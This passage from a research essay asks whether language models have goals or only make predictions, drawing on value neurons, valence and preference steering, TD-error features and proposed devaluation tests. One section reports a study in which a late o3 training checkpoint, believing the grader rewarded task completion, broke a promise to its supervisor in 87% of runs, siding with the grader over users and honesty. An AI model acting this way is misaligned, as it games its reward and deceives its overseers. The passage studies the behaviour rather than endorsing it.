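where γ is the discount factor and s + a is the text with the new token added. (Their version also allows for chance in what follows an action.) They give a simple way to see why. With n states and k actions in each, a reward consists of nk numbers. A policy fixes only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state add up to one. That leaves n numbers free, one value for each state. Perfect knowledge of how a model behaves therefore tells us nothing about its value function, unless we know the reward as well. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends results of this kind beyond finite lists of states and actions.

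*Direct Value Optimization* (2025) states the result accurately when it says that a language model can be seen as an optimal Q-function "under some reward". *LC-ERD* (2026) reads more into it. It treats a model's raw output scores as Q values, recovers a reward from them, and concludes that pretraining implicitly builds a reward for logical consistency. But the same steps applied to a model trained on horoscopes would recover a reward that favours text that sounds like horoscopes, so if the recovered reward favours logic, that is because the training text was logical.

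A further problem with recovering a reward from output scores is that the reward can change without changing what the model writes. *From r to Q* (2024) proves that, for text, each reward corresponds to exactly one optimal Q-function, and each optimal Q-function to exactly one reward. Adding 5 to all the scores at one position therefore changes both the Q-function and the reward, but every probability stays the same.

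Cao and colleagues show that one can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, by observing the agent in sufficiently different environments. Their proof assumes that the agent is optimal for a single fixed reward, but whether a language model pursues such a reward is what is in dispute. The proof also requires actions to have different consequences in different environments, and when a model is only writing text, adding a token always has the same immediate result.

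Comparing a trained model with its base model seems more promising, because the difference should reflect what the training rewarded. If training maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model, the difference between the two models' log probabilities is proportional to the reward, apart from a term that is the same for every response. Xu and colleagues used this difference to score steps in the same search where they tested dopamine neurons. Average accuracy was 63.5%, lower than with random choices and almost nine points lower than with dopamine neurons. Hidden states evidently contain useful information about success that this method does not recover from the models' probabilities, so the case that success is a goal has to depend on what the hidden states do.

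### Stopping, checking and turning back

A defender of the goal reading can accept all this and still argue that value neurons are important, because the value of the present state can help a model decide whether to continue, even though it cannot help it choose between two words. If the current approach has a 0.2 chance of success and a fresh start has a 0.6 chance, the model should start again. It can compare the two because later tokens can draw on the hidden states from when it had only read the problem. The model could also use a running estimate to judge when an answer is good enough to submit or when a result needs checking. These decisions matter a great deal in long reasoning, where switching off value neurons does the most harm.

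Such regulation might still be ordinary error control. When computers exchange files over a network, the sender attaches a checksum to each packet of data, a number calculated from its contents. If the number does not match on arrival, the receiver discards the packet and the sender transmits it again. The system usually delivers the right file, but nobody thinks it wants the file to be right. It responds to every mismatch by resending, without estimating whether that will help, so if a fault corrupts every packet in the same way, it will keep resending until it reaches a limit. A system with a goal would try something else when it expected that to work better.

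The evidence on how reasoning models regulate themselves is mixed. Zhang and colleagues had a program stop the model as soon as the probe was confident enough in an intermediate answer. This saved up to 24% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy, and they conclude that the models have information about correctness but do not use it efficiently. When a model keeps checking an answer that its hidden state already marks as correct, it looks more like it is following a habit than pursuing a goal. But a reward that depends only on the final answer does not penalize extra checking, so a model whose only goal was to be right could reasonably check repeatedly.

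Lugoloobi and colleagues found that a model reasons longer on problems that people find harder, even when it reliably solves that kind of problem. This is only weak evidence that the model doesn't adjust its effort to its own chances of success. Length is a poor measure of doubt, because a problem the model always solves may still need forty steps. Ward and colleagues noticed that adding random noise to the hidden state also made their reasoning model write "wait" more often, while its text stayed coherent. The model may have been reacting as it would to any disturbance, or it may have detected that something had gone wrong.

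Whether a model has a goal or only error control may also depend on how it acquired its habits. Two models could have the same estimate of success and the same tendency to turn back when that estimate falls, even if one learned them through RLVR and the other by copying text in which people turn back. If a desire depends on the function a state has acquired, the RLVR-trained model may want to get the answer right while the imitator does not, although both would write the same things. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, this history makes no difference, and neither model has a goal unless it compares its options.

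## Do language models act on internal signals of good and bad?

Researchers have changed what language models do by altering several other internal signals that separate good from bad in some sense. None of these experiments involved value neurons, but some come closer than the work on value neurons to showing that an internal evaluation changes a choice.

### A maze of office emoji

In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) trained language models in mazes tiled with emoji of office supplies, where nothing should have looked good or bad before training. At each step, the model moved in one of four directions. Reaching a triangular ruler earned a reward, reaching a rolodex brought a punishment, and receipts were neutral. After training, they averaged the hidden states at moves that led to each kind of tile.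 They then subtracted these averages from one another to get one direction for rewarded moves and another for punished moves.

Han and colleagues then steered the models on tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding the punishment direction made a model describe its state in negative terms, express more doubt, refuse more requests and backtrack excessively. The direction also raises the probability of words for failure and impossibility, and it aligns with the model's representations of negative emotions. The reward direction has the opposite effects. The results were the same when they swapped which emoji earned the reward, so the effects don't depend on an existing association with rulers.

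Han and colleagues call this a functional welfare axis. They define functional welfare as how well or badly things are going for a system relative to its goals, judged by its behaviour, and they make no claim about experience. The LessWrong post *desiderata for functional welfare experiments on llms* defines the term similarly. Both definitions assume that the system has goals, so the name of the axis is not evidence that the system has them.

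The axis also tracks correctness. On maths problems and on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the reward direction is more active when the model's answer is right, and the punishment direction is more active when it is wrong. This holds among answers given with similar confidence, so the axis doesn't only reflect confidence.

Steering a model that never saw the maze along directions taken from its maze-trained version has all the same effects on its expressed mood, backtracking, confidence and refusals. However, the axis does not respond to the maze's tiles in models without maze training. Maze training therefore seems to have attached an existing signal to a new target, roughly as one would expect if the signal belonged to a goal. But Han and colleagues built the axis from trained models' hidden states on rewarded and punished moves, so it was bound to separate those moves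 in the trained models. Most of the effects also remain when supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples, replaces reinforcement learning. If learning by imitation can also activate the axis, its activity in a model does not show that the model is pursuing a reward.

The paper describes the reward and punishment directions as nearly antiparallel, meaning that they point in almost opposite ways. A reader asked how much of this comes from the way Han and colleagues chose their contrast sets. Write a_G, a_M and a_P for the average hidden states at moves that led to a reward, a punishment and a neutral tile. The two directions are

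v_G = a_G − (a_M + a_P)/2 and v_M = a_M − (a_G + a_P)/2.

Without the neutral moves, the two directions would be a_G − a_M and a_M − a_G, which are exact opposites whatever the model has learned. Including the neutral moves only reduces this problem. Suppose the three averages are equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle, so that reward is no more opposed to punishment than to neutral. The two directions then run from the centre of the triangle to two of its corners, 120 degrees apart, so their cosine is −0.5.

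Andy Han replied that the two directions are still opposed when the baseline is the neutral average alone. This is a better test, because in the same triangle the directions from the neutral corner to the other two would be 60 degrees apart, with a cosine of +0.5. They can be nearly opposite only if neutral moves lie roughly between rewarded and punished ones, as they would on a scale from bad to good.

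The reader also asked whether the axis tracks the total reward of a whole run through the maze, which would make it more like state value. Han expected it would but had not yet tested this. When asked whether a trained model sees itself as seeking the rewarded tile, Han said that the results were unclear and that the models probably do not come to like the emoji outside the maze.

### Two meaningless zones

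Sentiment, confidence and backtracking describe how a model continues its text, not which option it chooses. The experiments also changed them while steering was on, so the added direction could have acted directly on the words the model was writing. Berg and Kaiser (2026) designed an experiment without either limitation in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*.

Valence is how good or bad a state is. To find a direction for it, Berg and Kaiser had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write short first-person passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, and negative ones, such as frustration and dread. For each model they studied, they subtracted the average hidden state over the negative passages from the average over the positive ones. They then removed the ten directions along which neutral passages varied most, leaving the valence vector.

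In each session, the model visits two zones with arbitrary names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2. It visits each one six times and writes a few sentences about its experience there. During visits to one zone, the researchers add the valence vector to a middle layer, with a positive or negative sign. Then they switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

The steering changes what the model writes. In one session with strong negative steering, the model described flickering lights and oppressive silence in the steered zone, and at the end it chose the other zone. The model could read these gloomy descriptions, so they could explain its choice without any hidden signal. When Berg and Kaiser ran such transcripts through the model again without steering, the text alone still shifted the choice.

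To remove this influence, the researchers altered only the model's KV cache, which serves as its memory of the conversation. As a language model reads, each layer stores two lists of numbers for every token, called keys and values, and later tokens draw on them. In the second version of the experiment, the model writes all twelve passages without steering. The researchers then run the transcript through the model again and add the valence vector only at the tokens in one zone. The text is the same with and without steering, and no steering is applied when the model chooses, so the two conditions differ only in the cache.

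Berg and Kaiser measure the choice by the margin

m = log p(steered zone) − log p(other zone),

and the hidden effect is the margin with the steered cache minus the margin with the unsteered one. In one session with OLMo-2-32B, an open model, full positive steering raised the margin from 1.78 to 3.53. The odds of naming the steered zone rose from about 6 to 1 to about 34 to 1. The model named that zone in both cases, so this measure can detect a change in the model's leaning that does not change its answer.

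The hidden effect grew with the dose and had the expected sign in five of the seven models (OLMo-2-32B, Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3-14B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.1-8B). Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B showed no robust effect. Full doses were large, at 15% to 70% of the hidden state's typical size, depending on the model. But when the researchers tried weaker doses in three models, they could still detect an effect at one thirty-second of full strength.

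When asked which zone to avoid, all five models became less likely to name a positively steered zone, so steering does not just make a zone's name easier to produce. Random directions of the same size had much smaller effects, as did directions for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small, and fast versus slow. Most of the models could still reproduce their passages almost as accurately as before, so steering did not work by disrupting their memory of the zones. Positive steering still made the models favour the steered zone when each visit contained no description, only the zone's name and an empty reply, though Gemma also responded strongly to random directions.

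These controls are good evidence that the models choose based on an internal representation of something like goodness or badness. Zeroing value neurons had no comparable result. A sceptic can still say that the steering works like adding an adjective to a zone's description. Describing a zone as "pleasant" would also raise the odds of choosing it, even in a model that only predicts which zone a character in the text would pick.

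### The effect of preference training

OLMo's developers have published versions of the model from several stages of its training, so Berg and Kaiser could look for when the hidden effect appears. They gave each version the same steered transcripts. The effect was almost absent in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. Most of it appeared during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The last stage, which used RLVR, slightly reduced the effect.

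The valence vector hardly changed across the four versions. Vectors computed separately from each version had pairwise cosines above 0.995. So the base model could already represent the difference between pleasant and unpleasant, and preference training apparently connected this difference to the choice.

However, the base model may have been indifferent because it did not treat the final question as a request to choose the nicer zone. Base models have not been trained to answer an assistant's questions, and this one also responded weakly to the visible text. If so, later training may have taught the model how to answer such questions, which increased the hidden and visible effects together. The small decrease after RLVR is also weak evidence, because that stage rewarded verifiable answers and the choice between zones has none.

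### Visits by other people

Berg and Kaiser rewrote the transcripts so that someone called Maya visited the zones, and steered only the passages about her visits. This affected the model's own choice about as much as steering passages about the model's own visits. The effect was 1.08 times as large in OLMo-2-32B, 1.01 times in Qwen2.5-32B and 0.99 times in Llama-3.1-8B. These ratios ranged from 0.64 to 1.22 when the wording of the question changed, but steering the model's own visits did not consistently have a larger effect in any model. One might expect a consistent difference if steering gave the model a good or bad state of its own.

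When the model and Maya visited the zones in the same conversation, the model distinguished between itself and Maya to some extent. In the two models tested this way, steering Maya's visits had 80% to 88% of the effect of steering the model's own. Predictions of Maya's choice depended more on Maya's visits. But steering also shifted predictions of the choice of a third person, Sam, who had never been to either zone, at least as much as it shifted the model's own choice.

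Berg and Kaiser conclude that the steering mainly changes the value the model assigns to the zone, which the model then uses for whoever has to choose. That doesn't rule out a goal. A person who reads a friend's miserable letters from a town may decide not to move there, and we would explain the decision by what the person wants. But the result for Sam fits the prediction reading particularly well. The model is only making a forecast about Sam, yet the same hidden change shifts that forecast as much as it shifts the model's own choice. The model may make its own choice in the same way, by predicting what an assistant would say after visiting a nice zone and a nasty one.

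### Clearing a bad state without seeking a good one

In another experiment, Berg and Kaiser let OLMo-2-32B control the steering. They told the model they were adjusting its processing, without saying what the adjustment did, and had it write for two turns with the adjustment on. They then offered it one tool to apply the adjustment to its next response and another to clear it. In later rounds, the adjustment was on unless the model cleared it.

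| Steering in force | Rounds in which the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Full negative dose | about 35% |
| Half negative dose | about 21% |
| Positive doses | 4–5% |
| Random directions | about 7% |

The model rarely applied positive steering to itself. It could call a tool that applied the steering at a strength it chose. After full positive steering, it called the tool in the first round, when no steering was active, in 13.5% of conversations. This was more than the 6.5% for random directions but not detectably more than the 10% in conversations where the model had experienced no steering.

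A system that tried to maximize its valence signal should do both things, but this model did only one. It behaved more like a thermostat that switches on only below a threshold. The model may also have had little to gain, since its descriptions were already mildly positive without steering. It also had only a couple of turns to learn what an undocumented tool did.

The failure to seek positive steering is weaker evidence about other goals. A model trying to solve a problem would have no reason to raise its own estimate of success, because a higher estimate would not improve the solution, but it would have a reason to remove a disturbance that made the estimate wrong. The asymmetry is therefore evidence against a goal of feeling good, or of whatever functions as feeling good, but is compatible with goals about the outside world.

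It is also unclear whether clearing the steering was a choice in the same sense as picking a zone. The negative steering was active while the model decided whether to use the tool, and the model could read the text it had written under it. In the maze experiments, steering in a negative direction made models backtrack. Calling a tool that resets the conversation's settings may be another form of backtracking, triggered directly by the added vector. In one published transcript, the model denied having any experiences and cleared the negative steering in the same reply.

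### Choosing between tasks

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied preferences that models already show, unlike preferences between meaningless zones, which no model had a reason to hold before the steering began. They offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, which included maths problems, everyday requests and harmful requests, and let the model choose which to do. From these choices they calculated a utility for every task, which is higher the more reliably the model picks that task over others. They then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the hidden state at the end of each task's text.

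These utilities measure worth from the model's own choices, like the exchange rates between juices in the monkey experiments. The work on value neurons has no such measure. On new tasks, the correlation between the utility predicted by the probe and the actual utility was 0.867 for Gemma and 0.943 for Qwen. It fell only to 0.834 and 0.872 when the probe had seen no tasks on the same topic. A probe trained on another model's numerical summary of the text did worse, so the subject of a task does not explain all of the correlation. Some of a task's utility may still reflect the chance of success, since a model could prefer the kinds of task it does well.

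The weights of the probe define a direction that Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. In Gemma, they added it at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. The probability of choosing a task rose from about 0.01 when they steered strongly against it to about 0.99 when they steered equally strongly in its favour. Steering with random directions at the same strength had no effect. Of all the signals discussed here, this one most clearly ranks options and makes a model more likely to take the option it ranks higher, as a goal would have to.

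So far, the result has appeared only in Gemma. The same method produced no comparable swing in Qwen-3.5-122B, even though the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. Qwen sends each token through only some of its parts, and Gilg and colleagues suggest that steering a single layer may work differently in such a model. Even within Gemma, the probe predicted best at layer 32, while steering worked best at layer 23. These results suggest that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where, or whether, a model uses the information the probe reads.

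The preference vector also responds when the model's preferences change. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful requests from an existing dataset, had a language model rewrite each one as a harmless request on the same topic, and paired every request with a response that complied. Under the ordinary assistant persona, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower on average. After a prompt that made the model play an evil character, it scored them 1.15 higher. The comparison probe, which used only the text, still scored the harmful versions lower under the evil persona. A measure of harmfulness should not have changed with the persona, so the preference vector seems to measure what the current character favours.

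A probe trained only on the assistant's choices even partly predicted the evil character's. Its predictions correlated with the evil character's utilities at 0.243, although the assistant's own utilities correlated with that character's at −0.146. In Gemma, steering along the assistant's vector also controlled the choices of every other persona the researchers tried it on. Steering could make the model choose tasks that went against the prompt that sets up the persona, which suggests that the vector doesn't simply track compliance with that prompt.

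This dependence on the persona fits both readings. On the goal reading, the model takes on a character's aims and uses the same mechanism to pursue them, whatever they are. On the prediction reading, the mechanism represents what the character in the text would like, and the model writes accordingly. As with Maya and Sam, the model seems to use the same representation for several people. But a probe for the ordinary assistant was useless on a version of Qwen that had been trained, rather than prompted, to be sadistic, and vice versa.

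### Pain, pleasure and the numbers two and three

Experiments with emotional language need particular care, because a probe can succeed by detecting the words themselves. In *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, Bianco and Shiller (2026) asked Gemma-2-9B-it to pick 1, 2 or 3 and told it to maximise points, which depended on the number it picked. Some prompts added that choosing 3 would cause pain, and others that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. The model almost always avoided 3 when it came with pain, and often gave up a point to choose 2 when it came with pleasure.

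Bianco and Shiller's probes separated the pain prompts from the pleasure prompts perfectly in the first two layers. This is unsurprising, because one set contains the word "pain" and the other the word "pleasure", and a simple count of words also separated them well. They tested the probes on the same prompts they used for training, and present the results only as a description of those prompts.

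Steering is more informative. Adding the difference between the average pleasure state and the average pain state shifted the model's preference between 2 and 3, with the largest effect in the attention output of layer 14. Replacing or removing the signal at single attention heads suggested that many heads contribute to the effect. However, the design always tied pleasure to 2 and pain to 3, so the steering direction also separates prompts that single out 2 from prompts that single out 3. Steering could therefore favour 2 even if the model made no use of pleasure or pain. Pairing each feeling with each number equally often would separate the two explanations.

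### TD errors from points in the prompt

The dopamine neurons that Xu and colleagues describe respond to a changing chance of success, but the model receives no reward while it is writing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3 70B received rewards as it played a small game whose full record stayed in the prompt. In each round, the model first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange, and then made a second choice. Only the second choice earned points, so the model had to learn which fruit led to more of them.

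Llama often learned the best moves, though its weights never changed. Q-learning, a standard method that learns from TD errors, fit its choices better than a similar method that considers only immediate points. To look for TD errors inside the model, Demircan and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature in the 34th of the model's 80 blocks correlated at 0.58 with the TD error of a Q-learning agent. Its activity rose sharply when points were unexpected or when a choice led to the wrong fruit.

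Setting this TD feature to zero made Llama play worse and made its choices less like those of a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature in the same block that was least related to TD errors did not make Llama's choices less like Q-learning. Amplifying the TD feature in the negative direction also weakened the match between later features and the values of the moves. These effects are much more specific than the collapse after zeroing value neurons, because they include disruption of the quantities that a TD error is supposed to update. They also show that something like a TD error can drive learning within a single text. A defender of the goal reading could only assume this for dopamine neurons.

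But Demircan and colleagues attribute these features to training on next-token prediction, and their second experiment shows how the features could help with it. They gave Llama records of Q-learning agents navigating a five-by-five grid and asked it only to predict each agent's next move. Llama predicted better when the records showed the true rewards than when they showed random ones, so it was using the rewards. Its hidden states again contained features that followed the agents' TD errors, and zeroing four of them made its predictions worse. These TD errors belong to the agent Llama is predicting, and Llama gains nothing when that agent reaches its destination.

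TD errors don't have to involve reward. The same learning rule can estimate how often each place will come up later in a sequence, and the error is then the difference between the places expected and the places visited. Demircan and colleagues included such a task, in which the model sees a path through a network and no reward points.

### How close are these signals to value neurons?

Nobody appears to have compared any of these signals with value neurons. Researchers found the signals from different contrasts, and mostly in different models and layers. Evidence about these related signals therefore may not apply to value neurons.

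| Signal | What researchers used to find it | Where they altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | Right and wrong answers | Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, layers 2–5 |
| Value axis | Text before and after meeting a hidden requirement | Qwen3-8B, mainly layer 21 |
| Valence vector | Passages about good and bad states | Seven models, middle layer |
| Preference vector | The model's choices between tasks | Gemma-3-27B, mainly layer 23 |
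| TD feature | Errors of a Q-learning agent | Llama 3 70B, block 34 |

The value axis of Jiang and colleagues is the closest in meaning to value neurons, because it also concerns whether the current attempt is on course. They used a game in which the model rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a requirement it has to guess, and built the axis by comparing the text before and after a paragraph meets the requirement. They built a second axis, the boundary axis, from the same game by comparing the paragraph that first met the requirement with the next one, written after the user had approved.

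When Jiang and colleagues raised an option in the user's list along the boundary axis, the model picked it 44.1% of the time, up from 37.7%. Raising it along the value axis gave no increase. They suggest that the boundary axis represents how good a thing is, or how likely it is to earn approval. If so, the same model has one signal for how desirable an option is and another for how well its work is progressing. Value neurons seem more like the progress signal, but the best evidence that such signals control choice concerns the desirability signal.

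Training a model to prefer a word can apparently make it more confident in a different kind of task, even when the word has no bearing on success. Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train models to favour a particular word, then asked them to use it in a program's variable names. The models wrote shorter programs with fewer comments, as they did when the researchers steered them towards high value on the value axis. Other words had no such effect.

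Two signals for good and bad in the same model may behave differently. The preference vector controlled Gemma-3-27B's choices almost completely, but the valence vector had no robust effect on that model's choice of zone. The layer could explain the difference, because Gilg and colleagues found that steering affected choice mainly between layers 17 and 26, and Berg and Kaiser added their vector at layer 31. The vectors could also represent different things, with the valence vector representing a pleasant mood and the preference vector representing whether a task is worth choosing.

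Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a good place to begin a comparison, because Xu and colleagues found value neurons in it and Berg and Kaiser found an effect of hidden valence. For a valence vector v taken from the same layer as a set S of value neurons, the share of the vector that falls on them is

Σ_{i in S} v_i² / Σ_i v_i².

If S contains 1% of the coordinates, a random direction's share would average about 0.01. A much higher share would suggest a connection, unless equally large coordinates outside S scored just as high.

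## Which experiments would tell a goal from a prediction?

On maths problems with a reliable answer key, correctness, reward and a goal of succeeding would all favour the same answer, so experiments on them cannot show whether value neurons represent a goal or a prediction. Six tests could do better, because each separates things that usually occur together. Xu and colleagues have begun one by comparing value neurons before and after RLVR. Nobody appears to have run the others on value neurons, although most closely resemble experiments done on animals or on other signals.

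All six experiments need a probe that researchers train on ordinary problems and then keep fixed. If they retrained it after each change, it would learn to predict whatever new label they gave it. In this section, "the reading" means the estimate of success that this probe gives from a model's value neurons.

### Paying for wrong answers

Researchers could train a model further with a check that accepts certain wrong answers, and see whether the reading from its value neurons follows correctness or reward. The accepted errors have to be systematic. If the check accepted a random tenth of all wrong answers, the rewarded ones could not be predicted, and a predictor of reward would hardly differ from a predictor of correctness.

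Researchers could instead split problems at random into Set A and Set B and print the set's name above each problem. On Set A the check works properly. On Set B it accepts only the answer with the wrong sign, such as −12 when the right answer is 12. Once the model has learned this, they would show it correct and wrong-sign solutions from both sets and take the reading at the last token, where value probes do well. Xu and colleagues report an AUC there that stays mostly above 0.8 for four models on Minerva Math, a mathematics benchmark. The readings below are invented.

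| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.82 (Set A) | 0.66 (Set B) |
| Wrong sign | 0.38 (Set B) | 0.22 (Set A) |

A pure predictor of correctness would give the same number along each row, and a pure predictor of reward the same number down each column. In this example, being correct raises the reading by 0.44 on average, and being accepted raises it by 0.16. With c for correctness and R for reward, as before, every cell equals

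0.22 + 0.44c + 0.16R.

So this signal would mostly track truth, with some influence from reward. It could also track truth on some problems and reward on others, which averages wouldn't show, so researchers should look at individual problems too.

If Set B happened to be harder, both of its readings might be 0.1 lower, but the effects would still be 0.44 and 0.16. One reading is for a correct, rejected answer and the other is for a wrong, accepted one, so the drop cancels out when each effect is calculated.

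This experiment does not rule out every other explanation. Training that rewards certain wrong answers also makes the model write them more often, so a signal that tracks how common an answer is would rise too. To test for this, researchers could train another copy of the model to imitate the same wrong answers, equally often but without reward. If the reading from the value neurons rises as much in that copy, the reward is not the cause.

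Even a perfect result would only distinguish between two kinds of prediction, and would not show whether the model has a goal. A bookmaker who learns that the referee takes bribes will change the odds without caring who wins. Similarly, a model could change its prediction of success when it gets new information about how success is judged, without having success as a goal.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

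In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believes about the check without changing the check itself. They fine-tuned two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and training manuals. One copy's documents described an automatic grader that prefers one style of Python code and users who prefer another, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents never described how a model behaves, because otherwise the model could imitate what it had read.

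If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, their measure is

Δ = logit R(grader wants f, users do not) − logit R(users want f, grader does not),

where logit p = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader.

The method uses opposed preferences because an earlier version failed. When the documents described only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that serves its users might infer that they want whatever the grader rewards. It can't make that inference if the documents say that the users want the opposite.

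The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, applied this to four stages of the training run for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model favoured the grader more at later stages, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or EU law. Δ changed comparatively little when the grader was not involved.

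Another experiment tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Δ |
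|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The change between stages is the most informative result. Both stages had the same pretraining, so if the model had only learned from internet text that people do what they are paid for, the early stage should have shown the effect about as strongly. The later stage might have absorbed the documents better, but Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations and concluded that none adequately accounts for the increase. However, the evidence comes from one training run. The researchers also had to adjust the documents and the training substantially before the method worked, so a null result in a new model could mean only that the model had not adopted the new beliefs.

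The late model's choice depends on what it believes will earn reward, and no one has shown this for value neurons. A defender of the prediction reading could still reply, though the argument is weaker than usual, that reinforcement learning may have taught the model to write as a system that gets good grades would, and that the model can use the documents to predict what such a system would do next. A small Δ is not evidence against goals in general, because a model whose goal was to be right or to help its users would have a small Δ.

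Researchers could also measure value neurons in both copies while showing each the same finished program, so that only the copies' beliefs about reward differed. Neuron activity that predicts correctness would be the same in both copies, while activity that predicts reward would be higher in the copy that expects the grader to reward the program. This repeats the comparison between correctness and reward without a faulty check.

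Researchers could also replace one copy's value-neuron reading with the other's as it decides whether to break the promise. The two late copies differ by 78 percentage points in how often they break it. If the swap reduced this gap to 20 points (an invented figure), most of the influence of belief on choice would pass through the estimate. If the gap stayed near 78, the model would be choosing what the grader favors by some other route, and its value neurons would have little effect on the choice.

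### Raising the signal on one of two equal options

Suppose a model has sketched two approaches to a problem, and each succeeds in 60 of 100 runs when researchers let the model finish it. The researchers then raise the value neurons' activity at the tokens of one sketch, turn the intervention off, and see which approach the model continues. This adapts Berg and Kaiser's zone experiment, replacing the zones with approaches and their valence vector with value neurons.

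If value neurons encode a goal, raising their activity for one approach should make the model choose that approach more often, and a larger increase should have a larger effect. If they encode only a forecast that nothing else in the model uses, the choice should not change. But a prediction could also affect the choice if the model generates text by predicting what a competent solver would write next.

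The size of the effect would be harder to explain in other ways. As with the monkeys' juices, researchers could measure an exchange rate, here between the reading and the actual chance of success. Suppose one approach succeeds 50% of the time and another 60%, and the model usually picks the second. If the reading is an estimate of success that the model uses to choose, raising it by 0.1 on the first approach should make the model roughly indifferent. A vague signal of approval could also change the choice, but there would be no reason to expect it to offset real differences in the chance of success at that rate.

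This test requires changing the estimate while preserving the other information in the same coordinates. Setting the coordinates to zero would erase all of it. The change should be no larger than the natural differences between good and bad approaches. In the seven-billion-parameter model, the estimate is one number computed from about 36 coordinates, so researchers could move those coordinates by the same amount in about 35 other independent directions and hardly alter the estimate. If those movements change the model's choice just as much, the choice depends on something in the coordinates other than the estimate. As another control, researchers should raise an equal number of other coordinates whose values are typically the same size.

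A different question would help rule out the possibility that a high reading simply makes the model continue with a sketch. A teacher might ask the model which sketch to show the class as an example of a method that fails. If the model uses the reading as information about success, raising it on a sketch should make the model less likely to choose that one. A fixed habit of continuing whatever has a high reading would make the model more likely to choose it. The first result would show that the model can use the estimate for different purposes, though a good forecaster would also use it to answer a question about likely success.

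### Making the outcome worthless

Persistence may reflect a goal or only a habit. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a task in which a model builds a tower of 15 blocks, the tower falls, and the model can give up or start again. In another task, the metric is how many times the model measures a height before it settles on an estimate. The paper notes that a model can get stuck in a loop when it has to give the same output repeatedly, so this metric doesn't distinguish habit from deliberation.

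Animal researchers had the same problem with lever pressing. A rat that presses a lever hundreds of times may do it to get food, or it may have formed a habit that the sight of the lever sets off. *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981) separated the two by changing what the food was worth to the rats. Hungry rats earned one kind of food by pressing a lever and received another kind whatever they did. The experimenters then made some rats averse to the earned food and others to the free food. Experiments of this type create the aversion with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animals ill after they eat. When the rats could press the lever again, those averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food.

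The details of this design also apply to tests of language models. No food arrived during the test, so the rats could not learn from it that pressing the lever now led to something unpleasant. They had to combine what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food. The free food controlled for the general effects of illness. In a later test, Adams and Dickinson confirmed that the aversions in the two groups were about equally strong.

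Newer experiments often let animals eat their fill instead of making them ill. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice with limited training pressed a lever less after 45 minutes with the flavour they had earned than after 45 minutes with another flavour. *Dynamic responses of striatal cholinergic interneurons control behavioral flexibility* gives rats a choice of two levers and calculates

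(presses for the valued food − presses for the devalued food) / (all presses).

A rat that pressed 60 times for one and 20 times for the other would score 0.5, and a rat that ignored the change would score about 0.

Researchers could give a language-model agent the earlier choice between geometry and algebra problems, each with a 0.8 chance of success, and award a point for each correct answer. After some rounds, they would make geometry points worthless and let the agent continue without feedback. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes two ways to devalue an outcome: setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The first method is slower, but it makes it harder for the agent to pass by simply following an instruction.

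In the terms used for the monkeys, devaluation changes an outcome's worth, u, but not its probability, p. If the reading predicts correct answers, it should stay at 0.8 for geometry after devaluation. It should fall towards 0 if it is part of the agent's goal, but also if it only predicts points.

The choice alone would reveal little, because almost any capable model will turn to algebra. The paper on psychopathology makes the same point about devaluation tasks in general. They are simple enough that a system can solve them in many ways, so researchers have to intervene inside the agent. Here, they could hold the geometry reading at its old level after the devaluation. If the agent then went on choosing geometry, the outcome's worth would be affecting the choice through that reading. Such a reading would fall when the points lose their worth, and it would determine what the agent does. A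 sceptic could still call it a forecast of points, but it is hard to say what a goal would add.

A failure to respond to a change in rewards can also be misread. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes rats that kept pressing a lever after their food had made them ill. They also went to the food tray less often, so the food had lost its value and only the pressing was habitual. Without that second measure, researchers could have concluded that the illness had not devalued the food. They should likewise check that a language model has registered a change in rewards, for instance by asking it which problems still earn points.

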